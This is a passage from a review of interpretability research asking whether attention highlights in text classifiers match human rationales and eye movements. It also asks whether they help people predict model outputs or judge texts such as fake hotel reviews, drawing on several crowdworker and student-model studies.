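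The network's score rose to 0.79 against the consensus map, probably because that map leaves out words that mattered to only one or two workers. People scored 0.73 to 0.75, but against each other rather than the consensus, so the network did not necessarily outperform them. A worker's own map would score above 0.9 against the consensus, since by definition it contains every consensus word.

Sen and colleagues attribute the decline on longer reviews to their difficulty, because the main opinion is less obvious and reviewers are more likely to mention conflicting points. But difficulty for human readers accounts for only part of the decline. Agreement between people fell slightly, from about 0.74 to 0.70, while the bidirectional network's agreement with people fell from about 0.69 to 0.61.

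The one-directional network's attention was only slightly closer to people's choices than random weights would be, yet the network labelled 91% of the 50-word reviews correctly, compared with 93% for the bidirectional one. A model can evidently classify reviews well without giving its largest weights to the words that people mark. The rationale model is harder to compare because Sen and colleagues made it select about as many words as people did, which they acknowledge gave the attention models an advantage.

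### Adjectives and words of the opposite sentiment

People and the bidirectional network also favoured the same kinds of words. In 50-word reviews, adjectives made up 24% of the words that people selected and 23% of the network's, and singular nouns made up 38% and 37%. The published shares for the reviews as a whole are 2% for adjectives and 9.5% for singular nouns, but the column they come from adds up to only 32%. If that column is scaled up to 100%, adjectives make up about 6% of the text and singular nouns about 30%, so the preference for adjectives remains but the one for nouns is much smaller than it first appears. People and the network differed most clearly on past-tense verbs, which made up 0.7% of people's selections and 6.1% of the network's.

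Sen and colleagues measured this similarity by correlating the two distributions over word classes. Randomly chosen words reached a correlation of 0.85 with people's choices, so the researchers rescaled the score to make random selection 0 and a perfect match 1. The bidirectional network scored 0.91 on 50-word reviews, 0.84 on 100-word reviews and 0.36 on 200-word reviews. The one-directional network scored 0.54, 0.44 and 0.37. A high score on this measure is easier to reach than high overlap, because a model can highlight the wrong adjectives and still have the right share of adjectives.

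Sen and colleagues also used lists of positive and negative words to compare the words that people and models selected. In negative reviews, people selected one positive word for every five negative ones, a ratio of 0.20. The ratio was 0.19 for the bidirectional network, 0.44 for the rationale model, and 2.28 for the one-directional network, which selected more than twice as many positive words as negative ones. In positive reviews, people and all the models selected few negative words, with ratios of negative to positive words between 0.04 and 0.08.

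A person may reasonably mark a word of the opposite sentiment, such as "good" in "not good", which is on the positive list but forms part of a criticism. Such cases are unlikely to explain a ratio of 2.28 when the ratio for people was 0.20. A more likely reason is that each vector in a one-directional network can carry evidence from earlier words, so the network may get its evidence of a complaint from the vector at a later, positive word. Readers would then see "lovely" shaded dark next to the label "negative", with no way of knowing why.

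### Which sentences explain a rating?

Four years earlier, *Human versus Machine Attention in Document Classification* (Pappas and Popescu-Belis, 2016) had compared human and model attention to whole sentences. The study used 100 audiobook reviews with 1,662 sentences and star ratings for the story, the narrator's performance and the book overall. Crowdworkers saw one sentence highlighted in its review and judged how well it explained each of the three ratings, on a five-step scale from "not at all" to "very well". At least four workers who had passed a quality check judged each sentence, and the study used the majority answer.

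The model had a single attention layer over the sentences and was trained on 50,000 other reviews, with only their star ratings as labels. Its training data did not include which sentences people considered important. Pappas and Popescu-Belis counted how often the model's attention to a sentence fell on the same step of the scale as the workers' answer. The table covers the sentences whose human label received a confidence score of at least 80% from the crowdsourcing platform.

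| Rating explained | Share of sentences with confident labels | Same step | Same or neighbouring step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 12% | over 60% | 71% |
| Story | 7% | 33% | 43% |
| Overall | 4% | 26% | 52% |
| Random guess | – | 20% | 40–60% |

Pappas and Popescu-Belis give a baseline of 20% for exact matches, the rate expected from guessing among five steps. The baseline for landing within one step of the correct answer is higher, at 40% when that answer is at an end of the scale and 60% otherwise. Against these baselines, only the result for the narrator's performance is clearly better than chance. The 26% for overall quality is about 17 matches in roughly 66 sentences, where guessing would produce about 13. Someone who always gave the most common answer would also match at least 20% of the time, so even that baseline is easy to reach.

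In another test, Pappas and Popescu-Belis replaced one worker's answer for each sentence with the model's and checked whether the answers varied more. For story and overall quality, the model's answers fit with the others about as well as a qualified worker's, but for performance they did not. This reverses the order in the table because the workers agreed closely on performance and much less on the other two, so the model's answers hardly stood out there.

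### Comparing attention with eye movements

Marked words show what people select when they have to give reasons, while eye-tracking records how they read, including how long they look at each word and whether they return to it. Eye-tracking also gives a continuous value for each word, so researchers can compare these values with attention weights without dividing words into two groups.

Zhao, Zhang and Zhang (2022), in *Does Attention Mechanism Possess the Feature of Human Reading?*, used two collections of recordings of people reading. In ZuCo, 12 people read 400 sentences from film reviews. In ETSA-II, seven people read 392 short texts, including satirical ones, and labelled them by sentiment. Zhao and colleagues calculated attention directly from word vectors, without a recurrent layer, because they had found that recurrent layers change the attention weights.

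Zhao and colleagues compared the four words with the most model attention in each text with the four that people looked at most. The two sets shared about 50% of their words on ZuCo and about 40% on ETSA-II. The model's words overlapped less with a random selection, but the paper shows this baseline only in a graph. Two random sets of four words would share 4/17, or 24%, on average in a 17-word sentence and 40% in a ten-word sentence, so the reported percentages are hard to interpret without the length of the texts.

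Both the model and the readers favoured adjectives, but to different degrees. On ZuCo, adjectives were 1.7 times as common among the model's top four words as in the whole text, and 1.9 times as common among the words readers' eyes paused on most often. On ETSA-II, the figures were 2.5 for the model and 1.6 for the readers. The model may therefore have relied more than people did on openly emotional words, which is risky in satirical texts, where "brilliant" can be an insult.

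For transformers, the result depends on how researchers extract the attention. *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?* (Brandl, Eberle and colleagues, 2022) compared BERT and two other transformers with ZuCo recordings of people reading film reviews and looking for relations between people, places or other things in Wikipedia sentences. The researchers averaged the attention heads of the final layer and also calculated attention flow, a method that Abnar and Zuidema proposed alongside rollout. Attention flow treats the layers as a network of pipes, where each attention weight is the capacity of one pipe, and calculates how much can flow from each input word to the top.

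Brandl and colleagues report correlations between human gaze and BERT's attention for 48 Wikipedia sentences that people had read both normally and while looking for relations. When people were looking for relations, their gaze had a correlation of 0.12 with BERT's averaged final-layer attention and 0.62 with its attention flow. Training BERT on the task itself made no significant difference in the main experiment.

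The correlation of 0.62 is less impressive next to simpler baselines. A word's rarity in general English, which does not depend on the sentence, correlated with gaze at 0.49 during the same task. On the film reviews, word rarity and a traditional model of eye movements matched gaze better than any transformer did. People look longer at rare words because they take longer to process, whether or not they matter for the judgement. Part of the agreement between attention and gaze therefore probably reflects ordinary reading difficulty.

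Brandl and colleagues tested this directly by feeding a sentence's words to a trained BERT classifier, most important first, and recording how quickly the probability of the correct label rose. It rose fastest with importance scores from two small networks trained only on the task, although these scores matched gaze less well than attention flow did. So the words readers look at longest are not necessarily the ones that most help the classifier predict the correct label.

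A display that closely imitated gaze would also make a poor highlight, because it would colour most of the sentence. Brandl and colleagues used entropy to measure how evenly people's gaze was spread over each sentence. The average was 3.4 bits, equivalent to an even spread over about 11 words, and the maximum was 4.1 bits, equivalent to about 17.

Later work has extended these comparisons to chatbots. In *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025), 24 people read pairs of answers to the same prompt and chose the better one. Reading behaviour correlated more strongly with the attention of several transformers for the answers that people preferred, so the match varies with the text even when the models and readers stay the same. *Integrating Cognitive Processing Signals into Language Models* (2025), a review, describes diverse results across studies that used different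 layers, gaze measures and statistics, so there is no single figure for how closely transformer attention follows human reading.

*Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?* (2026) uses attention weights as inputs to a regression that predicts when readers' eyes jump back to earlier words. Because the regression can combine many weights in whatever way best fits the readers' data, even a good prediction would not show that any particular highlight resembles where people look.

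### When legal experts choose the passages

Restaurant reviews need no expertise, but many proposed uses of highlights do. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome*, studied a model that predicts whether the European Court of Human Rights will find a violation. The model is a version of LEGAL-BERT, which is BERT trained on legal texts. They extracted passages that were meant to explain its predictions with two methods:

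- MaRC learns a mask that hides parts of the text. It searches for a short set of passages that are enough to preserve the model's prediction and whose removal weakens it.
- ISR scores the words with several attribution methods and tries passages of different lengths. For each case, it keeps the passages whose masking changes the model's output most.

Attention weights are only one of seven scoring methods available to ISR. The others include attention scaled by gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and random scores. The study therefore tests extracted rationales in general and can't show how attention highlights would do on their own.

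One legal expert, Expert A, read the facts of ten cases in which the Court had found a violation and selected the passages that supported this outcome. For each case, a second expert, Expert B, then judged three sets of passages, one each from Expert A, MaRC and ISR. Expert B decided whether each set as a whole supported a violation and whether it was sufficient to infer one. Namazov and colleagues report that the model's "reasons" differed substantially from the experts', even though the extracted passages scored well on faithfulness.

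The extracted passages affected the prediction, but they were not the ones a lawyer would rely on. The disagreement may therefore reveal a problem with the model, which an extraction method that produced passages more like a lawyer's choices would have hidden. The reverse happened with the news sentences of Zhong and colleagues, where people approved of highlights that ranked the influential words poorly.

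The study used ten cases and a single judge, so it can't measure how often this happens. The choice of expert may also matter. *From Dissonance to Insights* collected rationales for the same court's cases from two specialists in international human rights law and found only weak agreement between them. It also found limited agreement between the experts and the models, but a model can hardly match both experts when they agree so little.

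### From agreement to usefulness

Sen and colleagues conclude that attention in bidirectional networks can serve as a human-like explanation of the model's predictions. Their results support calling the attention human-like for short restaurant reviews, but do not show that the highlights explain the predictions or help anyone. Sen and colleagues themselves accept the earlier evidence that attention is not faithful.

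A model can attend to the same words as people and still use them differently. In the sentence "The room was not bad", a person might mark "not" and "bad" because together they express mild approval. A model that misses the negation could put its two largest weights on the same words and label the sentence negative. The overlap score would be a perfect 1 even though the label is wrong. The score can't detect the error because attention weights don't show which label a word supports.

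If the model's attention matched people's word choices less closely when it made a mistake, users could treat an odd highlight as a warning. Sen and colleagues averaged their overlap scores over all reviews, so we can't tell from them whether this happens. Zhao and colleagues compared correct and wrong predictions on six statistics, such as the range and standard deviation of the attention weights. Only one of the 12 comparisons across their two datasets showed a significant difference. They used a strict threshold for significance and did not test whether the largest weights fell on different words, but the overall distribution of the weights seems to give little warning of a mistake.

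People mark different words, which limits what a designer could gain by making a model's attention match theirs more closely. Even if a model reproduced one Yelp worker's map exactly, it would score only about 0.74 against another worker's. Designers can train attention on human rationales, but they would still have to decide whose choices to imitate. A highlight that suits someone who marks keywords may look incomplete to someone who marks whole sentences.

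A highlight that matches the user's own choices may add little in a 50-word review, where the user can find the same words in a few seconds. Such a highlight is more useful in a long text, where the user might otherwise miss the relevant passage. But the bidirectional network's overlap with individual workers was lowest on the longest reviews, at 0.61, only about halfway between chance and the agreement between two people.

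## Can people predict a model's output from its attention highlights?

Experiments have not shown that attention highlights help people predict a model's output. In the most direct test, people who had studied attention highlights on film reviews guessed the model's labels correctly slightly less often than people who had studied random highlights, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Other studies of prediction mostly tested different attribution methods, asked people to give their own labels for the texts, or used images.

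Forward prediction is a stricter test than checking whether highlights match the words people would choose, because readers may still be unable to tell from matching highlights which label the model chose.

### How a forward-prediction experiment works

Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, ran a large version of this experiment with crowdworkers. A small neural network labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and a second one labelled newsgroup posts as coming from a group on Christianity or on atheism. The procedure had five steps:

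1. Nguyen sorted the texts by the model's label and by whether it was correct, then drew up to 50 from each of the four groups so that workers would see many mistakes.
2. An attribution method scored the words of each text, and the display highlighted the top 10 or 20.
3. Workers took a quiz that included mislabelled texts, so that they understood the task was to guess the model's output and not the right answer.
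4. Five workers read each text with its highlights, guessed the output and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.
5. Nguyen counted a guess as correct if it matched the model's output, even where the model was wrong.

445 workers judged film reviews and 406 judged newsgroup posts. They saw words chosen by LIME, by gradients, by word omission (deleting each word in turn and recording how far the probability of the predicted label falls) or at random. Nobody saw attention highlights because the networks had no attention layer. The table gives the share of correct guesses for film reviews with ten highlighted words. LIME's results come from its more thorough setting, with 5,000 altered copies of each text.

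| Highlighted words | Positive review, model correct | Negative review, model correct | Negative review, model wrong | Positive review, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 65.2% | 48.4% | 58.1% | 35.5% |
| LIME | 90.0% | 89.6% | 85.2% | 74.8% |
| Word omission | 93.2% | 91.6% | 84.5% | 78.1% |
| Gradients | 94.0% | 87.2% | 81.9% | 72.9% |

Workers clearly used the highlighted words. When Nguyen replaced eight of the ten words chosen by gradients with random ones, correct guesses fell from 94% to 74% in the first column and from 73% to 52% in the last. The workers' confidence changed far less than their accuracy. Across all film reviews, accuracy rose from 52% with random words to 87% with words chosen by word omission, while average confidence rose from 3.4 to 3.7.

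Even accurate highlights can fail to help people predict a model's output if the model associates the highlighted words with a label that readers wouldn't. The network had learned to associate the names "quentin" and "clint" with positive reviews. When it mislabelled one negative review as positive, these names were among the highlighted words, and most workers guessed wrongly.

### Labelling the text instead of predicting the model

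A participant can predict a model's outputs well without learning anything about the model. If a classifier labels 93.5% of reviews correctly, someone who ignores the highlights and labels every review correctly will predict 93.5% of its outputs. Predictions on the reviews the classifier mislabels are more informative, because a participant who gives the correct label for those reviews will predict the wrong output.

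Nguyen's newsgroup results show signs of this problem. With ten random words highlighted, workers guessed about 66% of the outputs correctly when the model was right and about 51% when it was wrong, probably because many of them labelled the posts themselves. In one of the two classes, highlights chosen by word omission did no better than random ones on posts the model labelled correctly (65% against 66%). On mislabelled posts they did much better in both classes (69% against 49% in one and 75% against 51% in the other).

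On film reviews, by contrast, many workers may have barely read the text. With ten random words highlighted, they guessed "positive" for 65% of the positive reviews and 54% of the negative ones, so their guesses hardly followed the actual sentiment. The reviews were long, and workers were paid three cents per judgement. Someone who ignored the highlights and labelled every review correctly would have matched the model on about 62% of this sample, compared with 52% for workers who saw random highlights. No group saw plain text, so we can't tell how much of the gain from good highlights came from information about the model and how much came from saving workers the reading.

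One solution is to hide the text. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, showed participants only the three words or short phrases that an attribution method had ranked as the strongest evidence. Participants guessed the class of the unseen text and said whether they were confident. A correct guess scored 1 if confident and 0.5 if not, a wrong guess scored −1 or −0.5, and "no preference" scored 0. The model, a convolutional network, had mislabelled half of the 100 texts in each dataset, always with more than 90% confidence.

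On Amazon product reviews, the words LIME picked scored 0.69 on average, and random words scored 0.06. LIME did nearly as well when the model was wrong (0.64) as when it was right (0.74). Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network and gives each word a share of it, scored 0.26 when the model was right and −0.01 when it was wrong. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni think LIME did well because it picks words whose removal lowers the probability of the predicted class. Their nine methods did not include attention. Attention highlights can mix evidence for both labels, so they might do worse on this test.

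Hiding the text creates another problem, because the selected words can reveal the label without explaining anything. In *The Explanation Game*, Treviso and Martins (2020) treat explanation as a communication game in which an explainer picks a few words and a "layperson", either a human or a simple classifier, tries to recover the model's output from them. They report that attention did better than gradients and erasure. But an explainer trained for this game could learn a code, such as sending a full stop for "positive" and a comma for "negative". Treviso and Martins therefore barred their trained explainer from using common function words and limited how often it could see the model's prediction.

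Good results for LIME or gradients are also weak evidence about attention, because the methods choose different words. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) compared the 10% of words in film reviews that each of several methods ranked highest. Attention and LIME shared only 15% of these words, compared with the 10% that two random selections would share.

### A direct test with attention highlights

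Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues also tested attention highlights on people, and avoided both problems by removing the highlights before the test. They gave 30 crowdworkers 60 film reviews each. Workers could study explanations of the model's predictions for 40 of the reviews, and had to guess its output for the other 20 from the text alone. The explanations were attention highlights for one group, LIME highlights for another and random highlights for a third. The model, a version of BERT, had mislabelled half of the reviews in the experiment.

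Workers correctly predicted 69% of the model's outputs after studying attention highlights, 68% after LIME and 75% after random highlights. The gap between attention and random highlights was about one review in 20 per worker and was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). Each group had only about ten people, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. It also had no group that studied the model's labels without highlights.

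If the model mislabelled half of the test reviews, someone who labelled every review correctly would match its output 50% of the time. All three groups did better than that. Workers may have learned something about the model from the examples, but the model's mistakes may also have fallen on ambiguous reviews, which people tend to mislabel in the same way. Pruthi and colleagues suspect that a few fixed examples are not enough to learn how a model behaves, and suggest letting people try their own inputs. They cite an earlier experiment in which Hase and Bansal gave people 16 or 32 examples and also found no significant differences between explanation methods.

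### CLS-A: labelling texts with attention highlights

*Evaluating Self-Attention Interpretability Through Human-Grounded Experimental Protocol* (Bhan, Achache and colleagues, 2023) tested a similar kind of highlight on more people. Its method, CLS-A, uses the opening token's average attention in the final layer, as Lai and colleagues did for hotel reviews. The classifiers were versions of DistilBERT, a smaller BERT with six layers.

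The participants were 100 employees of a data science consultancy. Fifty labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and the other 50 identified film genres, with 25 choosing between horror and comedy and 25 between action and drama. (The paper's results section instead gives group sizes of 100, 50 and 50.) Each participant labelled 100 texts whose words were highlighted in shades of blue. The shades in each text were based on CLS-A, LIME, SHAP or random scores. Bhan and colleagues set negative LIME and SHAP scores to zero so that all the methods used a single colour.

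| Task | Measure | CLS-A | LIME | SHAP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Seconds per text | 10.52 | 10.83 | 10.74 | 11.21 |
| Sentiment | Correct labels | 96.1% | 96.4% | 95.4% | 95.2% |
| First genre task | Seconds per text | 9.13 | 8.72 | 8.74 | 8.79 |
| First genre task | Correct labels | 80.9% | 79.1% | 80.4% | 79.9% |
| Second genre task | Seconds per text | 10.85 | 11.25 | 11.66 | 12.28 |
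| Second genre task | Correct labels | 85.9% | 84.9% | 80.0% | 83.0% |

People answered 0.7 seconds (6%) faster with CLS-A than with random colours on the sentiment task and 1.4 seconds (12%) faster on the second genre task. Both differences were statistically significant. On the first genre task, people answered more slowly with CLS-A than in the other three conditions, but the one-tailed tests could not detect a slowdown. Bhan and colleagues conclude that CLS-A helps about as much as LIME and SHAP, and it needs less computation because the model has already calculated the attention weights.

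These results don't show that people can predict the model's output. Participants labelled the texts instead of guessing the output, and Bhan and colleagues used only texts that the model had labelled correctly. The right label was therefore always the same as the model's output, and a participant could get every answer right while ignoring the colours. The comparison with random colours also doesn't show whether attention highlights speed people up at all. Random colours may distract readers by putting dark shades on words like "the", so participants could have been faster with CLS-A than with random colours without being faster than with plain text.

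Participants also tended to answer faster when the classifier was more confident, which Bhan and colleagues take as a sign that confident predictions come with better explanations. A simpler reason is that some texts are easy to classify. A review full of praise makes the classifier confident and takes a person little time to label, however it is highlighted.

### Predicting whether a model will be right

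Some studies ask people to predict whether the model will be right instead of what it will output. These questions are nearly the same when there are only two possible labels, because anyone who knows the right label and expects a mistake can predict the output. But if there are hundreds of possible answers, it is easier to predict that the model will be wrong than to predict which wrong answer it will give.

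In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) asked 180 people from their university's psychology subject pool this question. The model was VGG-16, a convolutional network, which identified birds in photographs. Akula and Zhu randomly assigned participants to nine groups of about 20 people. Eight groups each saw a different type of explanation alongside the model's predictions on some images, and the ninth saw only the predictions. Participants then judged which images the model would get right or wrong.

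Akula and Zhu calculated two percentages for each participant. "Justified positive trust" is how often the participant expected the model to be right on images it got right, and "justified negative trust" is how often the participant expected a mistake on images it got wrong. Their measure of reliance is proportional to the sum of the two. Someone who always expects the model to be right gets 100% and 0%, and someone who flips a coin gets about 50% and 50%, so both have about the same reliance score.

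Five of the groups saw heatmaps that Akula and Zhu call attention-based, and these groups did not differ significantly in trust or reliance from the group without explanations. Two other types of explanation did significantly better than the heatmaps. One, called TCAV, measures how much a concept such as stripes matters for a class, and the other shows how the image would have to change for the model to give a different answer. On a scale from 0 to 9, people rated the usefulness of the heatmaps between 1.5 and 2.1 on average, compared with 6.1 to 7.4 for the three explanations that were not heatmaps. The paper does not give the groups' trust and reliance scores, so readers can't judge whether the heatmaps had no effect or one too small to detect with groups of about 20.

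The title claims much more than the experiment tested, because none of the five heatmaps displays attention weights:

- CAM marks the image regions that are important for the predicted class.
- Grad-CAM does the same with gradients at the last convolutional layer.
- LIME alters patches of the image instead of words.
- LRP passes the prediction back through the network to the pixels.
- SmoothGrad averages gradients over several noisy copies of the image.

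VGG-16 has no attention layer, so there were no attention weights to show. Akula and Zhu started from Jain and Wallace's finding that attention agrees weakly with gradients in text models. They turned to images because they believed attention was faithful there, but two of their "attention" methods are based on gradients. If their result also held for text, it would count against the gradients and related methods that Bastings and Filippova recommend in place of attention.

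This failure may not carry over to text, since a heatmap on a photograph conveys less than a highlighted word. A reader knows what a highlighted "terrible" means, but a bright patch on a bird's wing could refer to its colour, shape or pattern. That may be why an explanation that names the concept did better. LIME was one of the heatmaps that failed here, although its highlighted words had helped Nguyen's workers a good deal.

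One negative result from image studies does have a parallel in text. Akula and Zhu asked people to rate three image networks of different quality on pictures that all three had classified correctly, and the heatmaps did not help people recognise the better network. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni had run a similar test with two text classifiers, one of which they had trained too briefly. On Amazon reviews, none of their nine methods helped people pick the better classifier significantly more often than random highlights did.

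### Attention maps with error maps

*Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (Ray, Cogswell and colleagues, 2021) did display attention weights, but over images. The model, a transformer, answers questions about photographs, such as "What kind of truck is this?" Crowdworkers saw the photograph and the question, judged whether the model would answer correctly, and earned a bonus for accurate judgements. The ordinary attention map averaged the final layer's weights on each part of the image.

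This map made no difference to workers' accuracy, which was 57.18% without it and 56.87% with it. Ray and colleagues found that workers expected a correct answer when the map highlighted the relevant part of the image. To measure relevance, the researchers correlated the model's maps with maps of where people look to answer the same question. The average correlation was 0.32 when the model answered correctly and 0.31 when it did not. The map usually highlighted the truck even when the model named the wrong type, so workers could rarely tell from the map that the answer would be wrong.

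Ray and colleagues then made two new attention maps. BestBERT used only the attention head whose relevance differed most between right and wrong answers. J-Att came from an extra network that learned to imitate human attention maps, so it no longer showed the model's own weights. They combined each map with an error map, which marks regions that may cause the model to answer wrongly. To make the error map, they trained the extra network to predict when the model would fail and used Grad-CAM to mark the image regions behind that prediction.

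| What workers saw | All questions | Model correct | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 57.18% | 64.02% | 49.31% |
| Ordinary attention map | 56.87% | 63.16% | 49.56% |
| BestBERT and error map | 60.00% | 59.53% | 60.42% |
| J-Att and error map | 60.13% | 65.21% | 55.06% |

Both combinations raised accuracy by about three percentage points. The paper's summary gives an expected improvement of 30%, which these averages don't support. With BestBERT and the error map, workers recognised 11 points more of the model's failures but 4.5 points fewer of its successes, so part of the change came from workers expecting failure more often. With J-Att and the error map, they recognised more of both, though the gain on failures was smaller.

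No group saw an improved attention map alone, so the error map may account for the whole gain. The extra network predicted the model's success with about 70% accuracy, while workers who saw its maps reached 60%. Telling workers the network's prediction directly might have helped more than drawing it on the image.

### Student models in place of people

Studies with people are expensive and rarely include enough participants to tell similar methods apart. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues therefore replaced the people with "student" models that learn to imitate a "teacher", the BERT classifier from their experiment with crowdworkers. A student trains on reviews with the teacher's labels and highlights, then predicts the teacher's labels for new reviews without highlights. Its score is the percentage of these labels it predicts correctly.

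Students learned from the highlights in two ways. In attention regularization, the training loss penalizes a student whose attention differs from the highlighted words. In multitask learning, the student predicts both the label and which words are highlighted. The table shows a BERT student trained with attention regularization on 1,000 reviews and a bidirectional LSTM student without attention, trained with multitask learning on 4,000 reviews.

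| Highlights during training | BERT student | LSTM student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 71.1% |
| Random | 90.6% | 75.8% |
| LIME | 91.3% | 77.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6% | 78.8% |
| Attention | 93.9% | 78.1% |

Attention highlights ranked first for the BERT students and first or close to first for the LSTMs. The LSTM in the table has no attention of its own, so the advantage doesn't come only from training a student's attention to match the highlights. But random highlights also raised this LSTM's score by 4.7 points, so the choice of words explains only part of the 7-point gain from attention highlights. Removing the highlights before the test also kept them from inflating the score by simply encoding the answer. When Pruthi and colleagues highlighted the first tenth of each positive review and the second tenth of each negative one, the BERT student's score fell to 82.8%.

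This method can show that attention highlights contain information about the teacher that a learner can use. With 8,000 reviews and multitask learning, the BERT student matched the teacher on 96.6% of reviews with attention highlights and 94.9% without. A student could raise its score just by getting better at sentiment, but a perfect sentiment classifier would match the teacher only about 93.5% of the time. To reach 96.6%, the student must have reproduced nearly half of the teacher's mistakes, assuming the teacher was also about 93.5% accurate on the reviews used for this test.

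Experiments with student models can't show that people would extract the same information. The BERT student adjusts its weights over at least 1,000 reviews, while the crowdworkers studied 40. It also receives the marked words exactly, whereas people misread the colours, as Schuff and colleagues found. Attention was the best method for the BERT students, yet the crowdworkers who studied attention highlights did no better than those who studied random ones. Pruthi and colleagues advise researchers to average results over several kinds of student model and, wherever possible, to check them with the people who will use the explanations.

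## Do attention highlights make people's own judgements more accurate?

Attention highlights improved accuracy little or not at all in the main experiment on this question. Lai and colleagues asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from invented ones. People who had no training and saw BERT's attention highlights were right on 54.1% of the reviews, compared with 54.6% for people who had neither training nor highlights in a separate experiment on the same task. Two other kinds of highlight did raise accuracy, but much of their advantage probably came from using two colours to show which label each word supported.

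### A task with room for improvement

In the experiment by Bhan and colleagues, people labelled about 95% of film reviews correctly even with random colours, which leaves little room to measure an improvement. Telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones is much harder. The dataset contains 800 genuine reviews from TripAdvisor and 800 written by Mechanical Turk workers who imagined a stay at one of 20 Chicago hotels, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. On the test reviews, BERT was right 90.9% of the time, and a support vector machine (SVM), a simpler linear classifier that gives each word a fixed weight, was right 86.3%.

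Lai and colleagues distinguish between models that emulate people and models that discover patterns people don't know about. A sentiment classifier emulates people, because human readers decide the right answer. The hotel-review model is the second kind, because the right answer depends on whether the writer stayed at the hotel. Highlights could help people more with such models, but they are also harder to understand, as the "Chicago" example showed.

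### The training phase

For this reason, Lai and colleagues gave some participants a short tutorial before the test, using ten reviews from the model's training data. Participants first labelled each review themselves. The screen then showed the true label, the model's label and the ten most important words in colour, and participants had to wait ten seconds before they could continue.

In the version that matters most here, an algorithm chose the ten reviews so that important words would come up repeatedly. It first calculated the overall importance of each word j:

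I_j = square root of (sum over all reviews i of W_ij)

W_ij is the word's importance in review i, or zero if the word is not among that review's top ten. The algorithm then searched for the ten reviews with the highest total importance, but counted a word only if it appeared in two reviews at least three places apart. "Chicago" would count if it appeared in the second and sixth reviews, but not if it appeared only in the second and third. This spacing rule comes from research on learning, which has found that people remember material better when they see it again after a gap.

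Other participants read guidelines taken from earlier papers on invented reviews. According to these, invented reviews contain more superlatives and more references to things outside the hotel, such as a husband or a business trip, while genuine ones contain more physical details, such as a small bathroom.

Lai and colleagues ran three experiments with 480 Mechanical Turk workers each, 80 per condition, and registered their hypotheses in advance. After a tutorial, each participant judged 20 reviews and earned a fixed payment plus five cents for every correct answer.

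The first experiment tested tutorials alone, with no highlights during the test. *Empowering Humans in Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, 2022) reports that accuracy was 54.6% without a tutorial and between 57.8% and 60.9% after the five tutorials. Only two of the five improvements were statistically significant, and the tutorials did not differ significantly from each other.

Participants' opinions were a poor guide to how much they had learned. Of those given both guidelines and selected examples, 90% found the combination useful, and the group then scored 59.2%. Only 61% of those given ten randomly chosen examples found them useful, but that group scored 60.9%, the highest result in the experiment.

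### Accuracy with each kind of highlight

The third experiment compared three kinds of highlight, each with and without training. Every participant saw each test review with its ten most important words in colour, but did not see the model's label. Attention highlights were in shades of blue. LIME and SVM highlights were green for words that suggested a genuine review and red for words that suggested an invented one. The tutorial used the same kind of highlight as the test.

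| Source of highlights | Colours | Accuracy without training | Accuracy with training | Found the tutorial useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT attention | One | 54.1% | 58.2% | 47.5% |
| BERT with LIME | Two | 59.2% | 64.9% | 57.5% |
| SVM weights | Two | 64.1% | 72.8% | 85.0% |

Attention did worst of the three sources on every measure. The differences between the sources were all significant (p < 0.001), and so was the overall effect of training.

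This experiment had no group without highlights, so the baseline has to come from the first experiment. There, people who saw no highlights during the test scored 54.6% without a tutorial and 57.9% after the same type of SVM-based tutorial. With attention highlights, the scores were 54.1% and 58.2%, a difference of half a point or less in each case. The gain from the tutorial was also similar, at 4 points with attention highlights and 3 points without any.

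Comparing groups across experiments is less reliable than comparing them within one, because chance differences between the recruits can affect the result. But people who had the tutorial with guidelines and then judged reviews unaided scored similarly in the two experiments that included this condition, with 59.2% in the first and 60.4% in the second.

Each condition produced 1,600 judgements, so the difference between two conditions has a margin of error of at least ±3.5 points. Attention highlights may therefore have raised or lowered people's accuracy by two or three points, a change too small to detect with this many judgements. They are unlikely to have had as large an effect as the SVM highlights, which put untrained participants 9.5 points above the unaided baseline.

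### Two different comparisons

The attention and LIME highlights came from the same BERT classifier, so a difference in model accuracy can't explain the 6.7-point gap after training. The gap must come from the highlights, which differed in both the words they marked and the colours they used, or from the tutorials built on them.

Trained participants were 7.9 points more accurate with SVM highlights than with LIME highlights for BERT, even though BERT was the better classifier. Lai and colleagues conclude that simple models are more useful than deep ones for supporting human decisions. That may be right for this task, but they tested only one model of each kind. The explanation method also changed with the model, and it may matter as much. Testing LIME highlights for the SVM would have helped to separate the two effects.

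SVM highlights may be easier to learn because they are consistent. The SVM gives "Chicago" the same weight in every review, so the word always has the same colour. LIME fits a new linear model to each review, so a word can be red in one review and green in the next. Lai also found that BERT's most important words generally varied more across reviews than the SVM's.

Consistency helps people who learn by memorising words, as many participants did. Before the main experiments, Lai and colleagues watched 16 engineering students work through tutorials and judge reviews aloud. Of the 12 who saw example reviews, seven relied on memorised words or simple pattern-matching. One explained a judgement by saying "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive". All 12 were confused about why the highlighted words suggested one label or the other. They could still use a rule such as "Chicago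 means invented" without understanding it, as long as the rule held across reviews.

### Testing the explanation from colour

Lai and colleagues attribute the poor result for attention to its highlights being a single colour, which doesn't show which label a word supports. The second experiment is a good test of this explanation, although it used highlights from the SVM. All 480 participants had the tutorial with guidelines and then received different kinds of help during the test.

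| Help during the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60.4% |
| Highlights in one colour | 57.8% |
| Highlights in two colours | 70.7% |
| Two colours and the model's label | 72.3% |
| Two colours, label and guidelines | 70.5% |
| Two colours, label, guidelines and a statement that the model is about 86% accurate | 74.0% |

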